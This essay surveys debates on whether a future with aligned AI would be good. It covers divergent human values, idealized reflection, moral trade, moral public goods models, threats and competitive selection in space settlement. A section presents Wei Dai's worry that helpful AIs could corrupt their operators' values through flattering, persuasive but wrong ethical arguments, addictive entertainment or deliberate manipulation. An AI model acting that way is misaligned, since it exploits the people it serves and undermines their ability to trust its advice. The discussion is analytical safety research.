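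Carlsmith points out that nothing in this argument is specific to AI. Yudkowsky's examples of futures that have lost nearly all value include one in which people repeat a single perfect experience forever and one in which they live in simulations with no contact with reality. Some of Carlsmith's friends endorse the values behind such futures. Classical utilitarians and negative utilitarians, who care above all about reducing suffering, have the same kinds of bodies and brains and often read the same blogs. But when their values are taken to the limit, classical utilitarians want a universe full of bliss and negative utilitarians want an empty one. Reflection might lead such people to agree, but Carlsmith calls this a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis".

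Anyone who fully accepts this reasoning will trust nobody else with the future. They won't even trust themselves tomorrow, because an ordinary experience such as reading a book or falling in love may have changed their values by then.

Carlsmith doesn't go that far. He thinks a great many humans would do much better than paperclips, and that the problem is partly the standard, which is how good the universe would be if a single agent became its dictator and pursued one set of goals as far as possible. People have never had to meet that standard to live together. They rely on shared norms and on checks that stop anyone from getting that much power. On this view, doubts about other people's values are a reason to keep power divided, though a world divided among several bad actors could still be bad.

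### Which reflective self to follow

Even one person's reflection may have no single end point. *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith 2021) examines the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever an ideal version of that person would value. In one example, Giovanni believes that it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, that it is fine to buy a suit with money that could have saved a distant child, and that there is no morally relevant difference between the two cases. An AI could show Giovanni that these beliefs conflict, but he could restore consistency by giving up any one of them. Giovanni would decide that there is a difference after all, while someone else with the same beliefs might stop buying suits.

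More information doesn't clearly help. Carlsmith imagines Galaxy Joe, a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world consists of intricate patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines, which compute something that the original Joe lacks the concepts to understand. Galaxy Joe says it is a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious. Joe could create a world of happy puppies instead, but Galaxy Joe says that would be a ridiculous mistake. Galaxy Joe may have discovered something precious, or he may have become an alien whose opinion no longer matters to Joe.

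Carlsmith gives the example of a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who hears about its effects may consider it brainwashing, but after reading it would think it had given them insight. If there is no independent truth about values, it's unclear what could make either verdict correct.

People could choose for themselves how to reflect, but they may be torn about that too, or choose badly. Letting their ideal selves choose is circular, like using the best voting system to decide which voting system is best. It doesn't help much if the ideal self approves of the process that produced it, because someone brainwashed into loving paperclips would approve of the brainwashing. More thinking doesn't settle the matter either, because there is no obvious place to stop. If ten copies of a person thinking for a thousand years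 would make a good judge, a hundred copies thinking for a million years would seem to make a better one.

Carlsmith concludes that people can take advice from the different versions of themselves that reflection could produce, but they have to decide which ones to follow, and that choice partly creates their values. These advisers might still agree on a lot. For example, hardly any of them would want to torture cats or eat as many bricks as possible.

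This makes it harder to use an intent-aligned AI to "figure out what we should use it for". The AI might predict that its operator will become an egoist if they read the novel this year, but stay an altruist if they read some philosophy first. The operator would still have to choose between the two.

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay argued that deferring to reflection is safe only for people with few firm convictions. They would gain a lot if everyone's reflection led to the same place, and lose nothing if it didn't. Others could give up something they think worth fighting for, in exchange for the rather arbitrary result of one procedure among many. So people who refuse to follow their reflective selves aren't necessarily being stubborn or selfish.

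### How a helpful AI could corrupt its operator

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI safety, worries about what the advisers might do to people's values. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data or designed to fool them, and Wei Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be more robust. People's values make sense in a small range of familiar situations, and outside that range their judgements may be close to random.

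An AI that counts as aligned because it sincerely wants to help could still easily take people outside the range. It could give them so much power so quickly that their moral development can't keep up, or invent entertainments far more addictive than today's video games. If it looks for whatever its operator would like most, it is in effect also looking for the operator's weak spots. An operator who asks for moral advice could get arguments that are extremely persuasive but wrong.

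Ordinary training could produce an AI that makes persuasive but wrong arguments about ethics. If developers ask professional philosophers to grade the AI's ethical reasoning, for example, the training will reward whatever persuades philosophers, which may not be true. A computer can check a mathematical proof, but nobody knows how to build a checker for most of ethics. Experiments on AI persuasion and flattery can measure how much people's opinions change, but not whether the new opinions are more accurate.

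Other people's AIs might corrupt someone's values on purpose. Training an AI to change a target's mind is easy because success is easy to measure. Defence is harder because nobody has a clear way to tell manipulation from useful discussion. People could block all outside messages, but then they would also stop learning from anyone else.

Several alignment researchers accepted Wei Dai's basic point but disagreed about its urgency. One replied that people can reason explicitly and notice when a situation is unfamiliar. Another commenter put more trust in gut feeling, because the feeling that killing a whole class of people is wrong may stop someone whose grand theory calls for it. Wei Dai answered that gut feelings come from the same narrow range of experience. For example, if a computer game accidentally evolved creatures that seemed to be sentient, the player would have to decide whether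 to shut it down. Leaving it running wouldn't automatically be the safe choice, since it could waste resources that would do more good elsewhere.

Wei Dai argued that even a superintelligent AI might not foresee and avoid the danger. He thought many operators wouldn't have considered it or wouldn't care, so their AI might not try very hard. Even a careful AI might not know how to ask for guidance without influencing the answer.

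Wei Dai suggested handing some of the judgement to computer emulations of people who live together in a safe, familiar virtual environment and take on new experiences only when they feel ready. Nobody can build this yet, and too sheltered a life could leave the emulations with poor judgement, so they would sometimes have to volunteer for unpleasant experiences. The journalist Christopher Hitchens, for example, thought waterboarding was an acceptable interrogation technique but quickly changed his mind when he tried it himself.

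It is hard even to say what counts as corruption. As *How to prevent “aligned” AIs from unintentionally corrupting human values?* puts it, "one ethical system's corruption is another ethical system's improvement". Once people and AIs have lived together for a while, it will also be hard to work out what people would have valued without AI. The problem already exists on a small scale. *An immediate danger from AI* considers people who let AI do their thinking instead of getting a real education. They may be giving in to temptation, or they may not care much about education, and they have no separate set of "true values" in their heads that anyone could check to find out which.

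### The case for a broad basin

Some people think that careful reflection would lead people from many different starting points to roughly the same values. Commenters on Carlsmith's 2024 essay attribute a similar view to Yudkowsky. One recalls him thinking that human morality has some basic pieces and common ways of combining them, so human reflection leads to a small part of the space of possible goals. Yudkowsky has written that even psychopaths share a moral frame of reference with other people if, fully informed, they would choose to take a pill that cured them. The commenter found this plausible, but didn't expect to be happy, or necessarily to exist, in a psychopath's ideal world.

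Another commenter on the essay gave a better reply, which is that people's values needn't match if they include concern for what others want. If Ana wants Ben to have the kind of future he would choose, she won't fill every galaxy with serenity, because her goals depend partly on his. This answers much of the two-utilitarians problem without any agreement about pleasure. But the concern has to survive reflection, which the commenter thought at least plausible "if you pick the right human". The birthday present example gives a reason for doubt, because in it reflection weakens this sort of attachment to a particular person.

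*Dialogue* is a recent exchange about whether goodness is a "natural abstraction", roughly a concept that very different minds would all arrive at. In it, the AI safety researcher davidad argues that leading language models now grasp what it means to be good and no longer merely mirror human values, a change he places somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. If that is right, there may be something for people and machines to converge on. But these models learned from human writing and human feedback, so their agreement with thoughtful people about ethics is weak evidence that an independent mind would agree too. Even if a model does grasp what goodness is, it may not be able to make its operator care about it.

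The breadth of the basin matters less than how quickly value falls off inside it. A commenter in Neyman's thread guessed, with very little confidence, that putting humanity in charge instead of the commenter would lose only about a third of the future's value, which would still leave a mostly-great future by the commenter's values. In the example of Ana and Ben, the loss is 99%. Both pairs of values could lie in the same basin, far from paperclips and brick-eating, and nobody knows how to measure which example is closer to the truth. People who never agree could still bargain, which Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a more promising route to a mostly-great future than convergence.

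People may also reflect better with others than alone. One commenter on Carlsmith's essay wouldn't trust anyone, including themselves, to reflect well alone, and the only way they knew to make the necessary philosophical progress was among many peers with roughly equal power. A single ruler with a superintelligent adviser would have no such peers, and could also choose an adviser that never disagreed.

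## Economic models: how very rich people would spend, trade and pay for shared goods

A ruler who never took moral advice might still spend most of the galaxies on other people, because one person can only use so much. Spending on oneself has diminishing returns, meaning that each further unit of resources adds less value than the last. A first house, for example, matters far more to its owner than a tenth. The wish to help others is usually satisfied more slowly than the wish for comfort, because there is nearly always someone else to help. So as people get richer, at some point they would rather spend another dollar on somebody else than on themselves.

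Suppose a woman gets √x units of satisfaction from spending x dollars on herself, and 0.001 units from each dollar she spends on others. Her next dollar on herself adds 1/(2√x) units, which falls to 0.001, the same as a dollar spent on others, when x reaches $250,000. She gives nothing away if she has $200,000, but if she has a billion dollars, she keeps $250,000 and gives away the other 99.975%. If she were only a tenth as altruistic, she would keep $25 million of the billion and still give away 97.5%.

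In *Convergence and Compromise*, Forethought's Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that after advanced AI, the people who make society's decisions will be millions or even billions of times richer than people today. With that much money, even those with only a very weak wish to do good could end up spending nearly all of it on doing good, so how selfish they were initially would hardly matter.

### Selfish wants that never fill up

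The argument fails if selfish wants have no limit either. Someone might think 2,000 years of bliss twice as good as 1,000, or want 2,000 blissful copies of themselves twice as much as 1,000. Moorhouse and MacAskill also imagine people who collect galaxies for their own sake or build more and more shrines to themselves. Two rivals could use up any amount of the universe if each wanted more galaxy-sized art installations than the other, although the commenter in Neyman's thread thought positional goods need not use up much of it.

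Wants like these are linear preferences, meaning that twice the resources are twice as good. Suppose the woman in the example also gets 0.002 units from each dollar she spends on copies of herself. She now spends $62,500 on ordinary comforts and everything else on copies, however rich she becomes. She spends nothing on altruism, even though it is half as strong as her wish for copies, because a dollar spent on copies always gives her twice as many units.

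As people get richer, they spend a larger share of their money on the wants that are slowest to be satisfied, which could be altruistic, selfish or ideological. Someone might want to spread one religion across as many galaxies as possible without asking whether that was good. Today's billionaires still keep most of their money, and nobody knows which of these wants will be most common among people a million times richer.

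### Moral trade

People with different moral views can make a moral trade, an exchange that each side thinks improves the world. Ord (2015), in *Moral Trade*, gives the example of two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian because she cares about animals. Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty, thinks animals don't matter morally, and eats meat mainly because it is a bit more convenient. They agree that Paul will give up meat if Victoria gives 1% of her income to poverty relief. Each makes a small sacrifice in return for something they care about much more.

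Even people with opposing goals can trade. If one colleague is about to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control and another is about to give $1,000 to a campaign against it, the gifts will roughly cancel out. Both may prefer to give the combined $2,000 to Oxfam instead.

Moorhouse and MacAskill apply the idea to space. Suppose most people think a common-sense utopia achieves nearly all the value there could be, while a small group of total utilitarians wants as many happy lives as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the utilitarians all the other reachable galaxies. The utilitarians would give up only one galaxy in 20 billion. If they are 1% of the population and would otherwise have received 1% of the galaxies, the deal makes their future almost a hundred times better by their own standards. The majority gains only the last 1% of the Milky Way, but it had little use for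 the galaxies it gives up. The deal works only if the majority doesn't mind what happens in those galaxies.

People could also trade because some want resources sooner, or are more willing to gamble on a distant galaxy that aliens may already occupy. A minority that cares about digital minds could pay everyone else to treat those minds better, which might be cheap. AI could help by searching for deals and making contracts that nobody can break.

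Some evidence suggests that people would accept such deals. Pelc (2025), in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, asked 2,244 Americans to imagine that they had $100 for a political cause and had met someone about to give $100 to the opposite one. Both could instead give their money to a charity such as a children's hospital. When the causes were Democratic and Republican, 86% said they would agree, compared with 73% when the causes were the two sides of the abortion debate. In the last days of the 2024 presidential campaign, Pelc asked 2,139 Democrats and Republicans about a similar deal that would fund public parks, and 83% agreed, including 78% of strong partisans.

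People give up nothing by accepting an imaginary deal, and $100 is a much smaller stake than a galaxy. Support may also be fragile. In the first survey, people who had just read about vote trading in Congress were less willing to agree, although Pelc had expected the comparison to make the deal seem more normal. The most common main concern, chosen by a quarter of people, was that the other person would break the agreement. Only 8% chose betraying their own beliefs.

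There are a few real examples. Ord reports that during the 2000 and 2004 US presidential elections, thousands of people used websites to swap votes with people in other states. Before the 2012 election, a site called Repledge offered to cancel out opposing political donations and send the money to charity, but it closed before making any trades.

Ord divides the problem of trust in two. Victoria needs to know that Paul has stopped eating meat and that he wouldn't have stopped anyway. Unbreakable contracts would solve the first problem but not the second, because a contract can't establish what Paul would have done without it. People might even take up a bad habit so that someone will pay them to stop. Also, a trade only has to be good by the standards of the people who make it, so everyone else may think it makes the world worse.

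### Trade between two linear views

The Milky Way deal works because one side is easy to satisfy. Ana and Ben, the utilitarians who want serenity and hilarity, would find it much harder to strike one. Suppose each owns half the galaxies and still values a galaxy used the other's way at a hundredth of one used their own way. Without a trade, each gets 50.5% of the value they would get if every galaxy were used their way. A trade helps them both only if some mixture of serenity and hilarity is worth more than 50.5% to each, and there may be no such mixture.

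Even a perfect mixture would not quite double what each of them gets. When two equal owners each care only about their own goal, trade can at most double the value each gets. Multiplying it by 100 would require at least 100 owners and a single use of resources that was nearly ideal by 100 different standards.

People who have more in common may have less to trade. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe two people who both think worship matters most, but worship different gods. Neither can offer the other much, because nobody can devote the same act of worship to both gods. Either would find it easier to trade with an environmentalist.

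Most deals may also come to be between people with linear views. Very rich people will already have satisfied the wants that have a limit, and people who are content with a little will tend to sell their distant galaxies to people who always want more. The timing of a bargain therefore matters, because many people might settle for modest comforts now but ask for far more once they were rich enough to take those comforts for granted.

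If trade adds little, what a linear view achieves will depend mostly on how much its supporters own initially. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that altruists will be about ten times as common among people with linear preferences as in the whole population. If one person in 100 is an altruist, altruists would make up about a tenth of the people competing for distant galaxies. Those altruists would still have to agree about what is good.

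### Threats

Bargaining also makes extortion possible. One party can threaten to do something another party considers terrible unless it gets what it wants. The target may end up worse off than if the two had never met, whether or not it gives in.

Carrying out a few threats could cancel out a great deal of good. If those threats use up 1% of all resources, the rest is spent well, and each unit spent on threats does 100 times as much harm as a well-spent unit does good, then the good is worth 0.99 and the harm 1, so the future is slightly worse than extinction. Threats also do damage when nobody carries them out. People with good values may be less willing to make threats, and so could lose most of what they own to people who are more willing.

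Moorhouse and MacAskill considered how trade would turn out on different moral views. They think that if people carry out threats on even a small but meaningful scale, a mostly-great future is likely only on easygoing views that sum goods and bads together without giving bads much extra weight. If something prevents threats, a mostly-great future becomes likely on most views except the linear ones. They conclude that preventing threats would be worth a large sacrifice, though they aren't sure that everyone would accept a legal system able to do it. There is little public research on this, partly because writing about threats could encourage people to make them.

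### Goods that everyone wants a little

People with linear preferences can gain far more from another kind of deal. Each gives up something that only they want, and together they pay for something they all want a little, rather than looking for a use of resources that is nearly ideal for everyone. A moral public good, such as the end of extreme poverty, is something many people want to exist for moral reasons, whoever pays for it.

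Economists have long known about the problem with such goods. In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), Milton Friedman wrote that the sight of poverty distressed him, but that "I am benefited equally whether I or someone else pays for its alleviation." People might therefore be willing to give if everyone else did, but not alone. Hochman and Rodgers developed the idea in *Pareto Optimal Redistribution* (1969), and Christiano gave it its present name in *Moral public goods* (2020).

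Christiano imagines a kingdom of a thousand nobles and a million peasants. Each noble earns as much as 10,000 peasants, and cares as much about their own welfare as about that of all the peasants combined. A dollar does 10,000 times as much for a peasant as for a noble, but the noble cares a million times less about any one peasant than about themselves, so giving a dollar away is worth only a hundredth of a dollar to the noble. But a tax of one dollar on every noble sends $1,000 to the peasants, which is worth ten dollars to each noble. All the nobles would therefore vote for the tax, even though none would give to charity. Christiano was answering the economist David Friedman, who had argued that private charity could feed the hungry as well as taxes do.

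Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor apply this reasoning to the far future in Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026). They begin by imagining a million people who each own a galaxy. Each person can fill their galaxy with copies of themselves or with something that everyone values, such as civilisations of happy people. Each values their own copies a thousand times as much as the shared good, and doesn't value anyone else's copies. If they decide separately, they all make copies. If they all switch to the shared good, each person gets a million galaxies of something worth a thousandth as much to them, which is a thousand times better than one galaxy of copies.

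### The model

Their fuller model has 10 billion people, a total wealth of $100 trillion, and three things to buy at a dollar a unit. Each person's satisfaction is

u = √x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g

where x is what the person spends on basics such as food and luxuries, y is what they spend on copies of themselves, and g is what everyone together spends on the shared good. The returns on basics diminish, while the other two terms are linear.

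Suppose first that one ruler owns everything. The ruler spends $400 on basics and the rest on copies, because after x dollars of basics the next dollar adds 1/(2√x) units of satisfaction, which falls to the 0.025 units from a dollar of copies when x reaches $400. The ruler never buys the shared good, because a dollar of it adds only 5 × 10⁻¹² units, one five-billionth as much as a dollar of copies. Spending the whole $100 trillion on copies would give the ruler 2.5 trillion units, while spending it all on the shared good would give 500.

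Suppose instead that everyone has an equal share of the money, $10,000, but no way to coordinate. Each person faces the same choice as the ruler, but with a smaller budget. Each spends $400 on basics and $9,600 on copies, and again nobody pays for the shared good.

If people can make a binding agreement, then for every dollar one person contributes, each of the others contributes a dollar too. Together they buy $10 billion of the shared good, which is worth 10 billion × 5 × 10⁻¹², or 0.05, to that person. This is twice what a dollar of copies is worth, so people stop buying copies. They also cut their spending on basics to $100, where the value of another dollar of basics, 1/(2√x), is 0.05. Everyone puts the remaining $9,900 into the shared good.

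| Who decides | Basics | Copies | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | Almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people who can't coordinate | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| 10 billion people who coordinate | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

Coordination raises each person's satisfaction from 260 to 505, although nobody has become any less selfish.

The agreement is worthwhile only if enough people join. With N people, a dollar towards the shared good is worth N × 5 × 10⁻¹² to each, which exceeds 0.025 only when N is above 5 billion. Spending on the shared good rises abruptly at that point. If 4 billion people shared the $100 trillion, they would spend nothing on it even with perfect coordination, while 6 billion would spend about $98 trillion.

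The threshold is 5 billion because the formula assumes that people value their own copies 5 billion times more than the shared good. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor find ratios of a few thousand or a few million quite plausible, and ratios of a few billion somewhat plausible. With a ratio of a few thousand, a small city of owners would be enough to fund the shared good, but a ruling committee of twelve would still buy only copies.

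### Other kinds of preferences

People today don't behave much like the people in the model. When they learn that a charity does far more good per dollar than they had thought, they rarely give it a much larger share of their income. They seem to set aside a roughly fixed share for good causes, whatever those causes achieve.

With preferences like that, coordination doesn't change how much people give to the shared good. If everyone gives 3%, it gets $3 trillion whether there is one ruler, many people who can't coordinate or many who can. This is better than the main model's result for a lone ruler, but much worse than its result for people who coordinate. If the shared good's value is proportional to spending on it, 97% of the possible value goes unrealised.

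Another possibility is that both kinds of spending have diminishing returns. Dividing up wealth can then reduce spending on the shared good unless people can coordinate. Suppose 100 people each get √x from what they spend on themselves and 0.1√g from the shared good. If one of them owns everything, that person spends about 1% on the shared good. If they divide the wealth equally and can't coordinate, the share falls to 0.01%, because 100 people have far more unmet wants than one. If they can coordinate, it rises to 50%.

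A ruler sometimes does better than even a well-coordinated group. If a fixed amount of spending fully satisfies each person's personal wants, a ruler has to satisfy only their own before spending the rest on the shared good, while a group may insist on satisfying all its members first. This makes little difference if everyone is extremely rich.

Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor found that coordination helped, or did no harm, with every kind of preference they tried. Their case for spreading power widely is less secure, because whether a coordinated group spends more on the shared good than a lone ruler depends on the exact shape of people's preferences. The original argument from diminishing returns still applies to a very rich ruler whose personal wants can be fully satisfied but whose altruism, however weak, cannot, so that ruler will spend nearly everything on other people.

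### Getting everyone to pay

The model assumes that people keep to the agreement, but each would do better by breaking it. Someone who continues buying copies while everyone else pays for the shared good gets 755 units of satisfaction, compared with 505 for those who pay. If everyone reasons this way, they all end up back at 260.

One possible solution is an assurance contract, in which people promise to pay only if enough others promise too. A single refusal ruins a contract that requires everyone to sign, but if only 90% must sign, each person can hope that enough others will do so. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor calculated that an assurance contract would succeed about a third of the time if 1,000 people were each asked to contribute a dollar and valued the shared good 1% as much as their own copies.

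Larger groups have more to gain from the contract, but it may still fail. If 100 million people value the shared good 0.1% as much as copies, the contract succeeds 99% of the time. If they value it 0.001% as much, the chance of success drops to 0.001%, even though each signer would get $900 worth of benefit for a dollar.

Superintelligence might not solve this problem, and it could create a new one. If people can edit their own values, someone who expects a contract to fund a shared good could make themselves stop caring about that good. Nobody would then ask them to pay, and others would still provide what they used to want. If everyone did this, nobody would be left to sign the contract. Extending it to everyone who had ever cared about the good wouldn't fix this, because people who had already changed their values would refuse to sign.

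For these reasons, Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor think that a government with the power to tax is the best method so far for funding shared goods. They doubt that social pressure works among more than a few thousand people. But taxes force people to pay for things they don't care about, and a majority may never fund what a minority values most. The government would also have to be able to tax the owners of distant galaxies while still answering to billions of voters, which may be hard to maintain if AI makes it easier to concentrate power.

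A stranger proposal, *evidential cooperation in large worlds*, needs no government. It holds that the universe may contain vast numbers of distant decision-makers who reason much as we do, and that our choices are evidence of what they will choose. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) traces it to work by Oesterheld in 2017 and to Hofstadter's earlier argument that two identical players who can't communicate should cooperate, since each can expect the other to make the same choice. On this reasoning, whether someone spends a dollar on a widely valued good or keeps it, they have evidence that countless others are doing the same. That removes the temptation to let others pay, and it gives even a lone ruler a reason to fund the shared good. But it works only if people accept this way of making decisions and their choices are linked closely enough to those of distant strangers.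 Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor disagree about how large the effect would be.

### What people might agree to pay for

In the model, a shared good is anything that many people want, even if it is harmful. If enough people want wrongdoers to suffer far more than they deserve, they could coordinate to pay for that on a huge scale, which would be worse for the world than if they had each bought copies of themselves. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor don't expect such cases to dominate, because most people's values aren't directly opposed. They also point out that a group with a shared goal is easier to threaten, since one threat can target something that all its members care about.

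People may also prefer to cooperate with a smaller group. Suppose a nationalist values a dollar spent on copies at 1, a dollar spent on the nation at 0.01 and a dollar spent on what all humanity values at 0.0001. If a billion fellow nationalists match each dollar, a dollar for the nation is worth 10 million. If all 10 billion people match it, a dollar for humanity is worth only 1 million. So the nationalist will join the other nationalists, even though humanity is ten times as large.

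Even a shared good that everyone wants could fall far short of the best one possible. Humans may care most about minds like their own, and so fill the galaxies with happy humans when the same resources could have given other kinds of mind much better lives. The outcome might be better if a moral truth exists, because many people might care at least a little about what is really best, and coordination would multiply the effect of that concern. But people might just as easily share a mild preference for keeping distant galaxies as nature reserves. Taxes would then go toward keeping those galaxies empty, when they could have paid for trillions of happy lives.

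## Theories of competition: whether rivalry would override what people want

Economic models of this kind take what people own as given and predict how they would spend it. Under competition, how people spend also affects how much they will own later. A group that spends on what it cares about may fall behind one that spends only on growing, even if both have AI that does exactly what they want. Rivalry could therefore produce a future that no operator would have chosen.

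Suppose two governments would both like to think for ten years before settling other galaxies. If both wait, each gets a future worth 50 to it. If only one launches early, it gets 80 and the other gets 5. If both launch early, they settle in haste and get 30 each. Each government asks its AI what to do, and each AI honestly advises launching early, because that is better whether the other side waits (80 against 50) or launches (30 against 5). Both governments launch early and get 30 instead of 50, although both AIs gave sound advice and followed every instruction.

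The two governments would gladly sign an enforceable agreement to wait. But competition can also work by selection, which is harder to fix by agreement. If some groups prefer to rush, they are acting on their own wishes, and they may come to own a growing share of all resources.

### Values that win by growing

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes two ways in which selection could keep producing cleverer and more complex things while removing everything people care about. In the first, people copy their minds into computers and the copies compete for work. A copy that hires a specialist program for arithmetic does better than one that does its own sums. Others hire programs to do their talking, and eventually to make decisions about their lives. Copies that insist on doing everything themselves gradually lose out. The economy could end up far larger than today's but with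 no conscious beings in it. In the second, the workers stay conscious but do nothing except dull, repetitive work, because anyone who stops for music or friendship earns less.

Bostrom thinks the last two centuries are a poor guide to future incomes. Average incomes have risen because the economy grew faster than the population. The population grew slowly because most people don't want as many children as possible and children take years to grow up. A mind in a computer could copy itself in days or less. If one such mind and all its copies each made one copy a week, there would be more than a billion after 30 weeks. No economy could keep up, so unless something limited the copying, average income would fall until it was barely enough to survive on.

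Dancing and poetry might survive if they are useful for showing off one's health or intelligence, which may be partly why they evolved. Bostrom doubts they would survive this way. Lenders already rely more on bank statements than on expensive suits to judge borrowers, and minds that an auditor could inspect directly would have even less need to show off.

All this is a reason to doubt that evolution leads somewhere good, but Bostrom does not offer it as a prediction. Accurate copying would prevent random changes in values, but it wouldn't help if some people already wanted to multiply as fast as possible, as some surely would.

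A group can lose to its rivals by dying out, or by growing more slowly than they do, so that its share of total wealth shrinks. Suppose two groups start out equally rich. One grows by 5% a year and the other by 4.5%, because it spends the difference on what it values. After 500 years of continuous growth, the first group is about 12 times as rich as the second. The slower group's share has fallen from half to about 8%, but it is about six billion times richer than when it started.

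The loss would matter little to someone whose wants have diminishing returns, but to someone with linear preferences it is most of what the group could have had. Bostrom counts the smaller share as a disaster too, because the faster group takes up space and energy that the slower group would have put to better use.

The size of the loss also depends on how long the growth lasts. If it stopped after 100 years, the slower group would still have 38%, but after 1,000 years it would have less than 1%. Growth of 5% a year for 500 years multiplies an economy by about 70 billion, so physical limits could well stop this growth before selection had gone very far.

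A government could tax those growing fastest and subsidise the rest, but it would then fall behind governments that didn't. Bostrom concludes that only a single global decision-making power could control the process.

### The frontier in space

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson applied the same idea to space settlement. He assumes that settlers want different things, that nobody controls them all, and that whoever reaches an empty star system first gets it. Each colony grows for a while and then launches probes, many of which never arrive.

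Let G be the average number of a colony's probes that survive to found new colonies, and suppose G is 10 for the colonies furthest out. Some of them could launch sooner, or build faster probes and accept more losses, and still have more than one survivor. Their descendants would pull ahead and form the new front. This continues until G falls to 1, when each colony at the front only replaces itself and going any faster would mean dying out. The settlers there then put all their resources into the next launch.

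Two of Hanson's results make the picture less bleak. Settlers who fall behind skip slow projects in their hurry to catch up, so they could leave large regions full of unused resources. In the two cases where Hanson could work out the best time to leave home, settlers with the values that selection favors would wait until their local economy's growth had slowed. This second result fits Ord's case for patience better than it fits the idea of a rush from Earth.

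Selection also needs many generations, and Hanson's settlers go through many because they travel in short hops. *Space races* contrasts this with a model in which probes cross much longer distances in a few generations. That leaves competition less time to change behaviour. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) also made the outcome depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

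### Copying a rival's strategy

Christiano described a reason for optimism in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is that whatever an unaligned AI could do to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could do something analogous and gain about as much. The name comes from a proof that the second player in games like noughts and crosses can't have a strategy that always wins, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy.

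The same reasoning applies to groups of people who all have aligned AI. If a ruthless group gets rich by building factories on the Moon, a kind group can tell its AI to do the same. The groups differ only in what they eventually do with the money, so a group that starts with 30% of the world's resources should keep about 30%.

In *Can Goodness Compete?*, a 2025 talk, Carlsmith went through ways in which this could fail, and readers added others. A group with good values may lose ground if:

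- AI that serves its aims costs more to build than AI that simply grows.
- It refuses to do something that works, such as lying, or using workers who suffer.
- It has something fragile to protect, such as human bodies.
- It pays to keep its descendants' values stable, while its rival doesn't care what its own descendants want.
- Its values are harder to spread by persuasion.
- It stops to reflect while others race ahead.
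- Its rival gains by burning resources that the group wants to keep.
- Even a very small party can destroy everything, so that a large share gives little protection.

Easy alignment removes only the first of these problems. Carlsmith thinks this is the clearest explanation for why people still find something frightening about a world where alignment has succeeded.

Conflict can also favor whoever minds destruction less. Suppose A values its own victory at 3, B's victory at 2 and mutual ruin at 0, while B values its own victory at 3 and everything else at 0. A moves first and can attack, wait or surrender. An attack has a 60% chance of victory and a 40% chance of ruining both sides. If A waits, B gets the same three options, and if both wait, each has a 50% chance of winning. B would attack, because 60% of 3 is 1.8 and 50% of 3 is only 1.5. A can therefore expect 1.8 from attacking, 1.2 from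 waiting and 2 from surrendering. So A surrenders, even though it has the same weapons and the first move. It could copy B's strategy and attack, but it prefers a certain victory for B to a 40% chance of ruin.

Wei Dai's more basic objection was that people make mistakes, and that an AI that respects its operator's mistakes will do worse than one that understands and pursues the operator's real goals. Christiano replied that the operator could give a broader instruction than starting a car company, such as telling the AI to make money and make sure the operator stays in control of it. That helps operators who think to ask for it, but Christiano also worried that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed a good idea at the time.

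### Spending later

In the growth example, the slower group spends while it grows, but it could instead grow at 5% like its rival and spend afterwards. Carl Shulman uses this point to argue that valuing happiness would hardly slow a civilisation's expansion.

Shulman imagines two civilisations expanding from neighbouring stars. The Eudaimonians like to fill star systems with people leading rich, happy lives, and the Locusts only want to spread as fast as possible. Both need probes with engines, fuel, factories and an AI that carries star maps and a vast library of technology. The Eudaimonians add instructions for what to do once the expansion is over, which might increase the stored data by a billionth and slow the probe by a trillionth. When the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind, which is less than the difference stray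 meteorites would make.

The reachable universe is finite, so this tiny handicap need not decide the outcome, as it eventually would in an endless one. As the universe fills up, there is less and less to gain from using up resources to expand faster, and the Eudaimonians can stop competing and start creating happy lives. Error-correcting codes would keep their instructions intact while they spread.

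Hanson agreed that this could work but said it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. It may be easier to build patience into a probe than to find it in a person. Another commenter wondered who would pay for instructions that would never benefit them, and whether defending a star system would use up all of the system's resources. The probes might also be able to suffer, and running out of energy might feel to them like starving. Shulman thought fuel and shielding would leave the probes little room for computing, so any suffering on the journey would be small compared with the happiness afterwards.

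Some of what people value can't be put off, though, such as living well during their own lifetimes and helping people who are ill now. And if rivals can still attack after the last galaxy is settled, the time to use resources for what people value may never come.

Patience may be an advantage. Suppose two people each have $1 million and earn 5% a year. One spends 4% of their fortune each year on pleasure. The other wants to help people in the far future and spends 1%. After a century of continuous growth, the first has about $2.7 million and the second about $55 million. If altruists tend to care more about the distant future than selfish people do, they could end up owning most of the world by saving more.

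But patient people need not have good values. Someone who wants to cover a galaxy with shrines to themselves in a million years will save just as eagerly. In Hanson's model, selection produces settlers with "infinite patience" about any investment whose returns keep up with the wave of settlement. An altruist who cares most about present suffering ought to spend early, and will fall behind those who save. Wei Dai raised a related problem in an exchange with Christiano: many people give the long run little weight now but might, on reflection, wish they had given it more, and by then much of the future's potential value could be lost to them.

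### Growth for its own sake

Shulman's reply works if burning resources for speed gives only a small advantage. Carlsmith considers settlers who burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Anyone who wanted to use galaxies, even to make paperclips, would find this crazy, so all such groups could agree not to do it. No such agreement is possible with locusts, because they want to burn resources.

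This doesn't require anyone to build a misaligned AI. An operator could want growth for its own sake, and a company or state that came to value growth slightly more than its rivals did might gain slightly on them.

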